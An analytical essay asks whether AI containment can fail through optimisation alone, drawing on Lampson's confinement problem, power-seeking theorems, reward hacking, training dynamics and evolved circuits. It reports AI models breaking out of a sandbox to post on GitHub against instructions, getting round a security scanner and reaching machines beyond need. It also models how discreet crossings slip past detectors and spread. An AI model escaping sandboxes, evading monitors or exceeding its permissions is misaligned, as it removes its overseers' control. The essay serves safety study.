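# Can AI containment fail through optimisation alone, without any wanting?

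## What containment, optimisation and wanting mean

AI containment is the practice of using technical barriers, permissions and instructions to keep an AI system's effects inside an area that people have chosen. It fails when the system has any effect outside that area, whether or not anything in the system aimed at getting out. A system may cross a limit because doing so helps it score well on its task, though people usually describe such failures as prison breaks, in which a captive wants freedom. Optimisation is a search among possibilities that keeps those scoring higher on some measure. The question is whether such a search can make containment fail without any wanting.

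OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a plain example. OpenAI was evaluating an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model found a real improvement, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated computing environment meant to contain its actions), and submitted the result on GitHub. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up on that part of the task.

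Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model sought to be free. It had two conflicting instructions and followed the one that led outside. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak was small, but nobody can take back a published idea, so its effect was irreversible, meaning that no restoring, revoking or repairing can undo it.

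### From confinement to sandboxes

Computer scientists worked on containment long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. A modern example would be a tax program that works out what its user owes and secretly reports the user's income to the vendor. Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as a file that the owner can open later. Less obviously, a program can encode information in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it loads the machine so that another program running at the same time can read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all".

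Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson thought this total isolation quite impractical, because it would forbid even routine requests to the operating system. The fallback was to let a confined program call only programs that are trusted or also confined, and then to list every remaining channel and block it or limit how much it can carry. He doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Leaks are also hard to notice, and a customer whose data has leaked generally has no evidence for a complaint, unlike one who gets wrong answers.

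In Lampson's problem, the intention belongs to a person, the program's owner, who uses the program to get data. Lampson did write of a misbehaving program's "attempt to escape", but this was a figure of speech and did not imply that the program had a mind. AI containment is a wider problem that covers every effect outside the chosen area, including leaked information. The system may also cross the boundary in a way that no programmer wrote into it.

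The remedies have changed less. Hook's *Confinement* (2007), a set of slides for a university course on computer security, starts from Lampson's problem and lists sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) as two means of isolation. A sandbox for an AI agent works the same way. The agent gets some files, a command line and perhaps a narrow connection to the outside, and software blocks the rest. OpenAI describes a further layer, found in many AI assistants, that blocks forbidden actions and asks the user to approve sensitive ones. Lampson's trade-off remains, because an agent that can reach nothing is of little use. A working sandbox therefore has openings, and its designers have to think of every one.

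Containment consists of four kinds of limits. A technical barrier makes an action impossible as long as the barrier works as designed. A permission belongs to an account or a key, and the machine can carry out the action but does so only for those who hold the permission. A written instruction, such as "post only to Slack", works only to the extent that training has made the model follow instructions. The fourth kind is an assumption that nobody wrote down because nobody imagined it would be necessary.

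OpenAI's report also has examples of these. In one incident, a model found that all its commands were hanging and issued another that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but this command timed out. Its permissions allowed the action, and OpenAI mentions no instruction against it; people take for granted that one does not deal with hanging commands that way. In another incident, a model accessed other live machines under its owner's account for no good reason, and tried but failed to access machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI judged both incidents minor. The NanoGPT submission is an odder mixture, since the model broke through a barrier and disobeyed one instruction while following another.

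What a containment failure shows depends on which kind of limit failed. A system usually has to search a lot to get through a well-built barrier, because the flaws are rare and hidden. It can violate an unwritten assumption without searching, and that may show only that it lacked a piece of common sense.

### Agents, rewards and scorers

The AI models discussed here are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers and hardly at all on rules a programmer wrote. An AI agent is one of these models using tools such as a command line or a browser. It issues a command, reads the result and issues the next command, sometimes for days.

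Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and the training software gives each attempt a number called the reward, then adjusts the network to make the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. In the usual setup, the network need not receive this number at all, so reward is unlike a treat that the model enjoys. The essay *Optimisation* argues that training shapes a model into something that takes high-reward actions, and that this does not require the model to want reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether some models come to aim at reward anyway.

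The scorer is the program or model that decides whether an attempt passed. For a coding task, it may run a set of tests; for an essay, it may be another AI model with a list of criteria. If the scorer checks only whether the tests pass, an agent that alters the tests earns the same high reward as one that repairs the code. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend.

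Many models also write text, called a reasoning record or chain of thought, while working out what to do. This text is useful but incomplete evidence about why a model acted, because a model can act on something the text leaves out.

### Selection and planning

The word "optimiser" covers two kinds of system that behave very differently behind a barrier. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) distinguishes a program that solves a mathematical optimisation problem from a thing that reliably pushes its surroundings in some direction, as human beings do. A system can be either one without being the other. However powerful a solver for linear programs (problems of maximising a quantity under linear constraints) is, its output will not push the world in any particular direction unless someone finds an ingenious way to connect it. A simple learning agent can push its environment in some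 direction without running an optimisation algorithm inside. It keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and looks up the best entry.

Skalse objected to a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which a powerful search for solutions finds a plan that begins with acquiring computers and removing people who might interrupt. Skalse found no explanation there of how powerful calculation leads to action on the world. One commenter replied that every calculation runs on physical hardware, so every solver already acts on its surroundings and only guardrails confine its effects to a small part of them. Skalse granted that the boundary between calculation and action can leak, and asked people to examine how much it leaks in each case. Another commenter gave what seems a better answer. Any running computer changes its surroundings somewhat, but it optimises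 them only if it systematically brings about a certain state there, and that depends on where its feedback comes from. If the feedback comes from inside the computer, only states inside the computer can improve its score. But many AI agents have scorers that check files, servers or websites the agents can also change.

Skalse distinguishes calculating from acting, whereas the distinction between selection and planning concerns how behaviour comes to fit an outcome. Selection is optimisation by keeping or reinforcing what scored well, as in evolution and training. Planning is optimisation by a system that chooses actions by predicting their results. *Optimisation* compares bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic with a hacker who finds a way into a secure system. Both get past a defence, but only the hacker foresaw the result. The bacteria became resistant because those that the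 drug happened not to kill left descendants. A planner can deal with a new obstacle as far as its understanding of the world allows, while a product of selection tends to do badly outside the conditions that shaped it.

A commenter on that essay doubted whether gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting neural networks, counts as selection, since it has no population of candidates to cull. The objection is fair as a point about mechanism, but for containment it matters more that both evolution and gradient descent can produce behaviour that gets past an obstacle without any foresight about the world.

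In practice, one process can run inside the other. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) contrasts a search that can try many candidates and keep the best with a controller such as a heat-seeking missile, which gets only one flight. A chess program does some of both. It plays a single game and cannot take back a move, but it searches through many continuations before each one. This kind of planning amounts to a search inside a model of the world. AI agents also have an outer layer of selection, because training by selection produced the network that may now be planning. When an agent crosses a limit, then, it may have predicted that the crossing would work, or it may be repeating a habit that training reinforced because similar moves worked before. An agent that spends an hour looking for a gap in a sandbox may be planning, or it may have a trained habit of trying one thing after another.

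### Three senses of wanting

Saying that an AI system has "gone rogue" implies something about its motives, but it is often unclear what. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quoted two experts on whether the word fits the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it, saying the agent did what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it in the sense of conduct far outside what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense of the model having malicious goals of its own. Much of the disagreement is about what sort of wanting "rogue" implies.

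Felt wanting is desire as a conscious experience, such as a thirsty person's desire for water. Functional wanting is an internal representation of an outcome that steers what the system does, whether or not the system experiences anything. As-if wanting is behaviour that an observer can predict well by treating the system as if it had a goal, regardless of how the system works internally.

The classic account of as-if wanting is Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how a person playing chess against a computer could predict its moves. One way is to trace the physical state of the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Another is to follow the program's design step by step, but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The person can instead assume that the machine is playing rationally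 to win, work out the best move given the information it has, and expect that move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It is a strategy for prediction that works whether or not the machine is conscious, and the person using it can drop it at will, as a repairman does. Dennett thought doubts about whether the computer *really* has desires were misplaced, since the predictions are the same whether one speaks of its desires or its goal-specifications.

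That is right for predicting moves but less satisfactory for explaining a failure, as another chess program shows. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) discussed Dennett's story of a programmer who said that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful because an opponent who believes it can chase the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program states that the queen should come out. Cummins described several ways this could happen. The program might consider its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will turn to the queen too soon. Or it might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit to draw the queen out. In that case, Cummins remarked, the goal is really the opponent's. He also mentioned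 a version he found boring, in which the program, while running, does construct the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece, which is the queen.

These programs may look alike to an opponent, but only the boring one has a functional want to bring out its queen. The same possibilities arise for an agent in a sandbox. It may represent getting outside as something to bring about, its ranking of actions may favour one that happens to lie outside, or the layout of the task may lead it there.

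Functional wanting is a weak requirement. Demski notes that real thermostats explicitly represent their target temperature, and that number does steer the heating. Anyone who doubts that a thermostat wants 20 degrees can set a stricter requirement. Cummins held that for a state to count as a belief, the system must be able to use it as a premise in reasoning and revise it on evidence, and one could require something comparable of a goal. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, worries that Dennett's account makes agency depend largely on the observer. On List's view, an agent controls its actions only if its beliefs and desires are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

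Present-day agents may well meet this standard. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of philosophical accounts of desire allow agents built on language models to have desires, and questions whether an account of desire needs to mention feelings. Philosophers who tie desire to the particular inner organisation of human psychology can still deny that these agents have desires, because artificial systems are organised so differently from people.

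### Two claims and the evidence for them

The title question therefore covers two claims, that containment can fail without felt wanting and that it can fail without functional wanting. As-if wanting doesn't add a testable claim, because once a system has repeatedly crossed a limit in ways that raise its score, an observer can nearly always describe it as if it wanted to cross it.

One clear case would show that containment can fail without felt wanting, provided the system is one that nobody seriously considers conscious, such as a simple program that searches for circuit designs. Trained AI agents are poor evidence either way, because there is no accepted test for experience in a machine, and a model's statement that it longs for freedom, or that it does not, may only echo its training text. A critic could accept the simple case but deny that it matters, arguing that mindless search can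 get past weak limits but that escaping a serious sandbox requires something more. Each case should therefore be judged on the strength of the limit as well as the absence of feeling.

The claim about functional wanting does not specify what the system wants. An agent might have a representation of the finished task that steers everything it does, but no representation of being outside containment as something worth having. If such an agent broke containment, that would show that containment can fail without a functional want to escape, but not that it can fail without any functional wanting. Showing the latter would require a system whose behaviour is not steered by any represented outcome, and the products of blind selection are the natural place to look for one.

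Watching a trained agent's behaviour is rarely enough to tell what it wants or believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why by comparing language models with animals. Observers can safely assume that an animal has drives to feed, flee, fight and mate, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and different combinations of them can predict the same behaviour.

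Experiments can narrow this down. Researchers can change the task so that crossing no longer helps the score. If the agent then stops crossing, it was probably doing so to raise its score. If it continues, habit or wanting to be outside becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers can also close one route and see whether the agent finds another, as a planner should. Finally, they can look for the supposed goal inside the network, alter it and see whether the behaviour changes, which comes close to testing List's condition directly.

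Reasoning records are easier to examine. In another incident that OpenAI reported, a model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked it. The model found a way round the scanner, and said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that its actions were meant to do this. That is fairly good evidence that the model represented getting past the scanner as a subgoal of solving the problem, but it is not evidence that the model disliked being confined.

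## The theoretical case that leaving the limits can raise the score

A limit can keep a system from reaching a higher score even if nothing in the system objects to the limit. In mathematics, constrained maximisation means finding the highest-scoring course of action among those that meet certain conditions. Removing a condition leaves all of those actions available and can add others, so the best attainable score either rises or stays the same.

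Suppose an agent has to repair a failing program. Honest repair passes the tests 60% of the time, and copying the answer from a server that the agent's instructions put off limits passes 90% of the time. If the scorer checks only the tests, copying raises the expected score by half and carries no penalty, because following the instruction is not part of what the optimisation maximises. This reasoning does not depend on how the agent works internally, so it applies to a blind search through programs as well as to a planner with desires.

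One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score for crossing a limit. In *The Off-Support Barrier*, Watanabe (2026) objects that with any finite penalty, crossing is still worthwhile if the gain is large enough. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point, crossing raises the agent's score by 0.3 points on average, and the scorer catches one crossing in ten. The penalty then has to exceed 3 points to make crossing a bad bet. Very large penalties cause a different problem, because detectors make mistakes. With a penalty of 100 points and false alarms in 1% of honest runs, an honest agent loses an average of 1 point per run, which is the most it could earn by solving the task. Many developers also penalise a model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. Watanabe notes that this limits the average drift but does little about rare extremes, which is where strong optimisation tends to go.

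The argument so far concerns the best attainable score, which trained models rarely reach. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) dispute the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. The network may be too small to represent the best behaviour, the training cases are only a sample of what the model will meet later, and the training algorithm stops before it has found the best settings. Any one of these errors makes the belief false. One of their examples is a vision model that fails on insects in unusual places because it learned to associate insects with leaves.

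A model may never find a way past its limits that would raise its score, and a model trained with an accurate penalty for crossing them may still do so in a situation unlike its training. Maier and colleagues go further and argue that strong optimisation systematically favours resistance to human control, because controls rule out some high-scoring behaviour. This conclusion seems too quick, because optimisation favours that behaviour only if the search can reach it and attempts at it raise the score on average, counting failures.

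### Instrumental convergence

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave a general reason to expect that the best course of action will often lie outside the limits. Certain intermediate aims help an intelligent agent whatever its final goal. An agent cannot finish its task if it is switched off, and resources and information are useful for almost any task. Bostrom called such aims convergent, because agents with very different final goals would arrive at them, and inferred that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many of the aims Omohundro and Bostrom list are forms of power. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) restricts the claim to agents that are intelligent and strategic enough and that plan in suitable ways. For an agent in a sandbox,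 the equivalents of money and influence would be a network connection, wider permissions or more computing time.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to put this argument into mathematics. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, and the agent's action in a state sets the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

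A small case shows how the theorem works. An agent stands in a corridor with one room behind the left door and two behind the right. It will stay permanently in whichever room it picks, and the rooms' rewards are not yet set. For any assignment of rewards that makes the left room best, swapping its reward with that of a room on the right gives an assignment that makes going right best. The right side has two rooms to swap with, so more assignments favour going right than going left. If each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the right door is the better choice two times in three.

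Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward an agent can get from that state, averaged over many reward functions. With random values of this kind, a dead end, such as being shut down, has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The same swapping argument applies wherever the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, as the two rooms on the right contain a copy of the one on the left. In those cases, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps more options open.

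The theorem's assumptions are strong. It covers only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave the policies that real systems learn to later work. "Most reward functions" means most of the ways of shuffling rewards among states, but developers don't choose a scorer at random from these. A test suite for code rewards something very specific, so it may well be an exception.

The theorem does help with the question of wanting, though, which both its critics and its admirers tend to overlook. A policy, as the theorem uses the term, could be a table in a file. The table need not represent power, options or even reward for the theorem to describe what it will do if it is optimal. If a search produced an optimal table for an environment in which leaving the sandbox opens up options, then for most reward functions the table would tend to lead outside, even though it contained no functional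 wanting.

Whether leaving opens up options depends on what happens afterwards. An agent that gets out and keeps everything it had inside has more options than before. If a monitor ends the run as soon as the agent crosses, the agent has no further options, and the same theorem then favours staying in. So a designer can sometimes reverse the result by changing the environment, provided that the monitor works.

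### Usefulness and pursuit

Philosophers have criticised the idea on several grounds. According to Tarsney, J. Dmitri Gallow accepts in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024) that some instrumental goals are convergent, but not that seeking power is one of them. David Thorstad concluded that the theorems from reinforcement learning do not show what they purport to show. Tarsney describes both criticisms as mainly negative, since they find a lack of support for the idea but do not try to refute it.

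Tarsney himself tries to rescue part of it, using a model that drops the assumption that the agent collects rewards along the way. The agent instead faces a finite tree of choices and chance events. Each branch offers a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent picks the branch containing the lottery it values most, and an observer who knows nothing of its goals treats those values as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In this setting, power is a convergent goal. The clearest case is when one branch offers every lottery that another does, plus others. Whatever its goals, an agent of this kind can't do worse by taking the larger branch, which is the same inequality as the one about removing constraints.

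But in many choices, neither set of options contains the other. An agent that leaves a sandbox may gain internet access but lose the local files it was working on, or use up time it needed for the task. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options, so in many situations an observer has to know the agent's goal to predict what it will do. Prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, but a flaw in a test environment does not often provide that chance.

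A different objection accepts that power would help agents achieve many goals, but denies that they will therefore pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Arson would increase many shopkeepers' profits, but very few of them commit it. To predict catastrophe, one would have to show that artificial agents care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity to achieve a goal.

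This is a good objection to the catastrophic conclusion, but it has less force against the modest claim that an agent may leave a sandbox, because an agent need not be very ruthless to read a file on the wrong server. The objection still has some force there, because training gives a model many dispositions, including a habit of following instructions. In OpenAI's NanoGPT case, earlier models reached the same barrier and gave up, through some mixture of inability and restraint.

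Containment can fail even without a general tendency to seek power. It is enough that, for a particular task and environment, some action outside the limit scores better than the actions inside it and the search can find that action. This claim is weaker than Bostrom's, and a developer can check it one task at a time, for example by finding out whether the agent could reach the answers.

To plan a way out, a system also needs some idea of what is outside. A chess program considers only chess positions, so none of its plans can involve the computer it runs on, the operator or the building. More computing power does not bring it any closer to escaping, and the same is true of Skalse's solver for linear programs.

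This argument does not cover selection, which needs no foresight. Evolved circuits, for example, have exploited physical effects their designers had not considered. But blind selection is unlikely to find a long sequence of steps that improves the score only when complete. Suppose leaving the limits takes ten exact steps, each with a one in a hundred chance of occurring. The chance of finding the whole sequence is one in a hundred billion billion, whereas a planner that understands the steps can combine them on its first try. Ignorance of the world is a weak safeguard for agents built on language models, since their training text describes networks, servers and operating systems at great length.

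### How a habit of crossing spreads

A crossing found once can become a habit if training reinforces it. Suppose that some policies keep the rules and succeed 60% of the time, as in the repair example, while others cross and succeed 90% of the time. In each round, training multiplies each kind's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The ratio of crossers to keepers therefore grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, every round. If the ratio starts at 1 to 99, crossers become the majority in the twelfth round, with a share of about 57%.

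If the scorer catches a fraction d of the crossings and gives those attempts a score of zero, crossers succeed at a rate of 0.9 × (1 − d), which equals the keepers' 0.6 when d is one third. Crossing dies out if d is higher than that, but if d is lower, detection only slows its spread, as these shares of crossers show.

| Crossings caught | At the start | After 6 rounds | After 12 rounds | After 24 rounds |
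|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 57% | 99% |
| 20% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 45% |
| One third | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.001% |

The threshold of one third gives less protection than it appears to, because some crossings are harder to catch than others. Suppose the scorer catches half of the clumsy crossings but only a tenth of the discreet ones. The discreet crossers then succeed 81% of the time, and their ratio to the rule-keepers grows by a factor of 1.35 per round. Even if they begin as one policy in a thousand, they make up about half after 23 rounds, and the clumsy crossers have almost disappeared. Someone watching only the alarms would see their number fall for a while and might conclude that training had fixed the problem.

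Crossing spreads only a little later if it starts out rare. If one policy in a million crosses at the start and nothing catches it, policies that cross are in the majority after 35 rounds instead of 12. But a share of exactly zero stays at zero, because there is nothing to multiply. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* builds on this fact, arguing that reward can act only on what the model has tried, so what it tries deserves as much attention as the reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, finds that starting conditions also matter, with a rich-get-richer effect in a similar model of reinforcement learning.

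Biologists and economists call this sort of calculation replicator dynamics. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses the continuous-time version, in which a behaviour's share x changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times its fitness advantage. The share grows slowly when it is small, fastest at one half, and slowly again as it nears one. The equation does not assume that any trader optimises, because good performers spread through imitation and flows of capital. The same paper notes that this differs from reinforcement learning, which updates a single agent, but *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) shows that replicator-like equations can describe both. For a single network, x is the probability that it will produce the behaviour, rather than the fraction of a population that has it.

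The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that each habit has a fixed success rate. Real models get better at honest work during training, which may close the gap before crossing the limits becomes common. The toy model in the essay *Physics of RL* allows for such improvement. It sorts attempts by whether the AI reasoned about how to get reward, and the skill behind each kind of attempt can differ in how fast it improves and how well it carries over to other training environments. Reasoning about reward may carry over to every environment that has a scorer, whereas a trick for one game often helps only in that game. The essay hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant. In the toy model, reward-seeking that starts out rarer needs more environments to do so. The essay lists the toy model's unrealistic assumptions, such as the clean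 division of attempts into two kinds.

In December 2026 Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a more general treatment by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their Trait Selection Decomposition quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they tested it on several training set-ups and models. The calculation above includes only one pressure, the difference in success, and assumes its size. Their framework is meant to measure such pressures in real training, so that researchers can use data to settle arguments about which traits will spread. It predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

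How far this happens in practice is unsettled. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning makes models care more about pleasing the grader. They took versions of a model from different points in its training, used invented documents to teach each one that its grader and some other authority liked different things, and checked which of the two it sided with. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. The pressure may therefore exist but be too weak to matter in some training runs. A habit of crossing the limits could also spread without any reasoning about reward, as the simple calculation allows. The rising rates of probing during OpenAI's training are compatible with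 either route.

### Many runs and shared discoveries

Even a habit that never spreads can cause a failure if enough agents run. If each run independently has a probability p of crossing a limit, the chance that at least one of N runs crosses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in 10,000 and N at 30,000, that chance is about 95%, and the expected number of crossings is three.

Smaller-scale testing would probably miss the problem. A developer who tries 1,000 runs before release will see no crossing about nine times in ten. The chance of any crossing in 30,000 runs falls below 5% only if the rate per run is under about one in 585,000. To be confident that the rate is that low, a developer would need well over a million test runs without a crossing. The formula treats every crossing alike, though most may be harmless.

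Runs of the same model are seldom independent. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a family of copies that follow one policy and all face the same state of the world, and notes that having many copies then does not spread the risk. The paper is concerned with whether developers will discard the family, but the same reasoning applies here. If 30,000 copies would all react to the same unusual server fault in the same way, the chance of at least one crossing may be well below 95%, because crossings tend to happen together. In the extreme case, all 30,000 copies cross on a single day and none cross on most other days.

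The effect is different when agents share discoveries. Suppose the runs take place one after another and the first agent to cross leaves a note that later agents can read. The chance of a first crossing is still 95%, but if one in ten of the later agents uses the note to cross, the expected number of crossings rises from 3 to about 2,050.

Sharing matters even more when crossing the limits takes several separate findings. Suppose it takes three, and each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any given one. A lone agent makes all three once in a billion runs, so among 30,000 isolated agents the chance that any succeeds is about 0.003%. If the agents pool what they find, each finding turns up about 30 times, and the group will almost certainly soon have all three, even though no agent has become more capable or more determined. A safety estimate based on isolated runs would understate the risk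 by a factor of more than 30,000, so controlling the channels between agents is as much a part of containment as controlling the boundary around them.

### What training data leaves open

Watanabe argues that training data alone cannot guarantee that a model will never leave its sandbox. The support of a data distribution is the range of inputs that can occur in it. Two networks may behave identically on that whole range and differently elsewhere. Both fit the training data equally well, so the data gives no reason to prefer either. Whether a model would leave its sandbox depends on what it does in situations that training did not cover, such as meeting a flaw that nobody knew was there. The limit is in this sense "off-support", and this is the barrier in the paper's title.

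The simplest example is a straight line, y = a + bx, fitted to data that all lie at x = 0. The data determine a but not the slope b. Taking more measurements at x = 0 or counting some of them twice does not help. Watanabe proves more generally that no reweighting of the training data can determine behaviour outside its support. That requires data from new situations, and the situations that matter change as the model changes.

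Large networks have a great deal of such freedom, though not all of their spare capacity counts. Some changes to a network's internal numbers, such as swapping two neurons along with their connections, are harmless because they leave its behaviour the same on every possible input. Watanabe subtracts these. The remaining changes leave behaviour the same on the training data but alter it on other inputs, and a developer cannot count them by looking at the training data alone.

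Watanabe argues that developers could build in a preference for the safer network from the start only if they could already tell the two networks apart, which is the problem they began with.

The theorem is mathematically sound, but its main proposition is close to a definition. It assumes that the limit depends on behaviour outside the training data, and concludes that the training data do not determine whether the model will stay within it. The theorem does not cover how models in fact extend what they have learned to new cases, which is the interesting question. Maier and colleagues note that networks often do well on new inputs that share the structure of the old ones, and a model that has stayed within the limit through a thousand chances to leave will quite possibly do so at the next. The argument rules out a guarantee but gives no estimate of how often a model will fail. It applies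 with most force to strong optimisation, because a search for higher scores tends to lead to situations that the training data lacked.

Watanabe concludes that training should instil dispositions that are hard to define exactly, such as a preference for legitimate solutions, because these will make bad behaviour rarer. Limits that can be stated exactly, such as "no outbound network" or "the answer store is unreadable", belong in the software around the model. No reward can override them there, and they apply whether or not the model is disposed to respect them. But they are only reliable if the software has no flaws, and an hour of sustained searching may find one.

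### The undecidability result

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that computability theory rules out a program that could inspect any AI system before it runs and report whether it will stay contained. They concluded that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

The proof rests on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If someone had a perfect containment checker, they could take any program and write a new one that first runs the old one, sealed off from everything, and then sends a message outside. The new program would break containment if and only if the old one stops. Checking the new program would therefore reveal whether the old one stops. Since no program can do this in every case, the checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem, which Watanabe cites, extends this to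 every non-trivial question about what programs do.

The result is correct but matters less than it may seem to. It concerns a checker that answers correctly for all programs, whereas someone running a sandbox has one system and can refuse whatever the checker cannot clear. The proof does not apply to a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know", though such a checker will reject some harmless systems, much as Lampson's total isolation ruled out useful programs. Many barriers also work without predicting what a program will do. A machine with no network connection sends nothing over a network, whatever program it runs and whether or not that program stops.

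The general proof does not apply to a neural network of fixed size. Watanabe notes that it is decidable whether any input from a given range can push such a network's output into a forbidden region, although the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. One standard method computes guaranteed bounds on the output over the whole range and, if these are too loose, splits the range and tries again. In a small demonstration where any output above zero was forbidden, the first bounds ran from −0.05 to 0.99, so they could not show whether the network was safe. After Watanabe divided the input range into 31 pieces, the bounds were tight enough to certify that it was. For another network, a single input that produced a forbidden output was enough to show that the network was unsafe.

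A toy network with one forbidden region is much simpler than an agent with a command line, and such a check covers only the range and the region that someone has specified. A proof that an agent cannot open a network connection would not cover a message left in a shared file if nobody had thought of the file as a way out.

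## Experiments with evolving circuits, programs and organisms

Experiments with artificial evolution have turned up many unforeseen ways past limits. An evolutionary algorithm scores a set of candidate designs, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. This process selects without planning, so its products can show whether getting past a limit requires wanting.

### Thompson's tone detector

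In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) let an evolutionary algorithm design a circuit on a real chip, a field-programmable gate array. This is a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. It had no clock or other timing component, and a cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task impossible.

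The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A desktop computer used each string to configure the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and higher-ranked strings had more offspring. The best of the original 50 strings produced a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. From about generation 4,100, the circuit worked without visible fault. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

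The circuit violated an assumption of digital design, that cells behave as logic gates and affect one another only through the wires between them. This is evidence that a wiring diagram can leave out connections that matter. Nobody was trying to contain the circuit, though, and Thompson had deliberately dropped the usual design rules to see how the search would use the hardware's physics, so the result is not evidence about strong barriers.

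Thompson found the missing connections by testing which cells the circuit used. He traced every path to the output and found that about half of the cells were not on one. A program then froze randomly chosen cells at constant values and kept each one frozen if the score did not drop. Only 32 cells affected performance, and some of these had no path to the output. Freezing one of these unconnected cells severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

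The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. In a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed scoring each future design on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that a design could not succeed by relying on one chip's peculiarities. Varying the test environment would also help with containment, but only against channels that differ between environments, because a system could still exploit a flaw common to all of them.

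### The evolved radio

Thompson's hidden connections stayed within a corner of one chip, but Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) described circuits that used equipment elsewhere in the room. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors through a matrix of switches. The aim was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, without the capacitors engineers normally use to set the timing.

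Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on oscillation alone could not guide the search. Layzell therefore also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But when Layzell examined the circuits with an oscilloscope, some that had scored well were not oscillating stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of scoring to pass for an oscillator's output.

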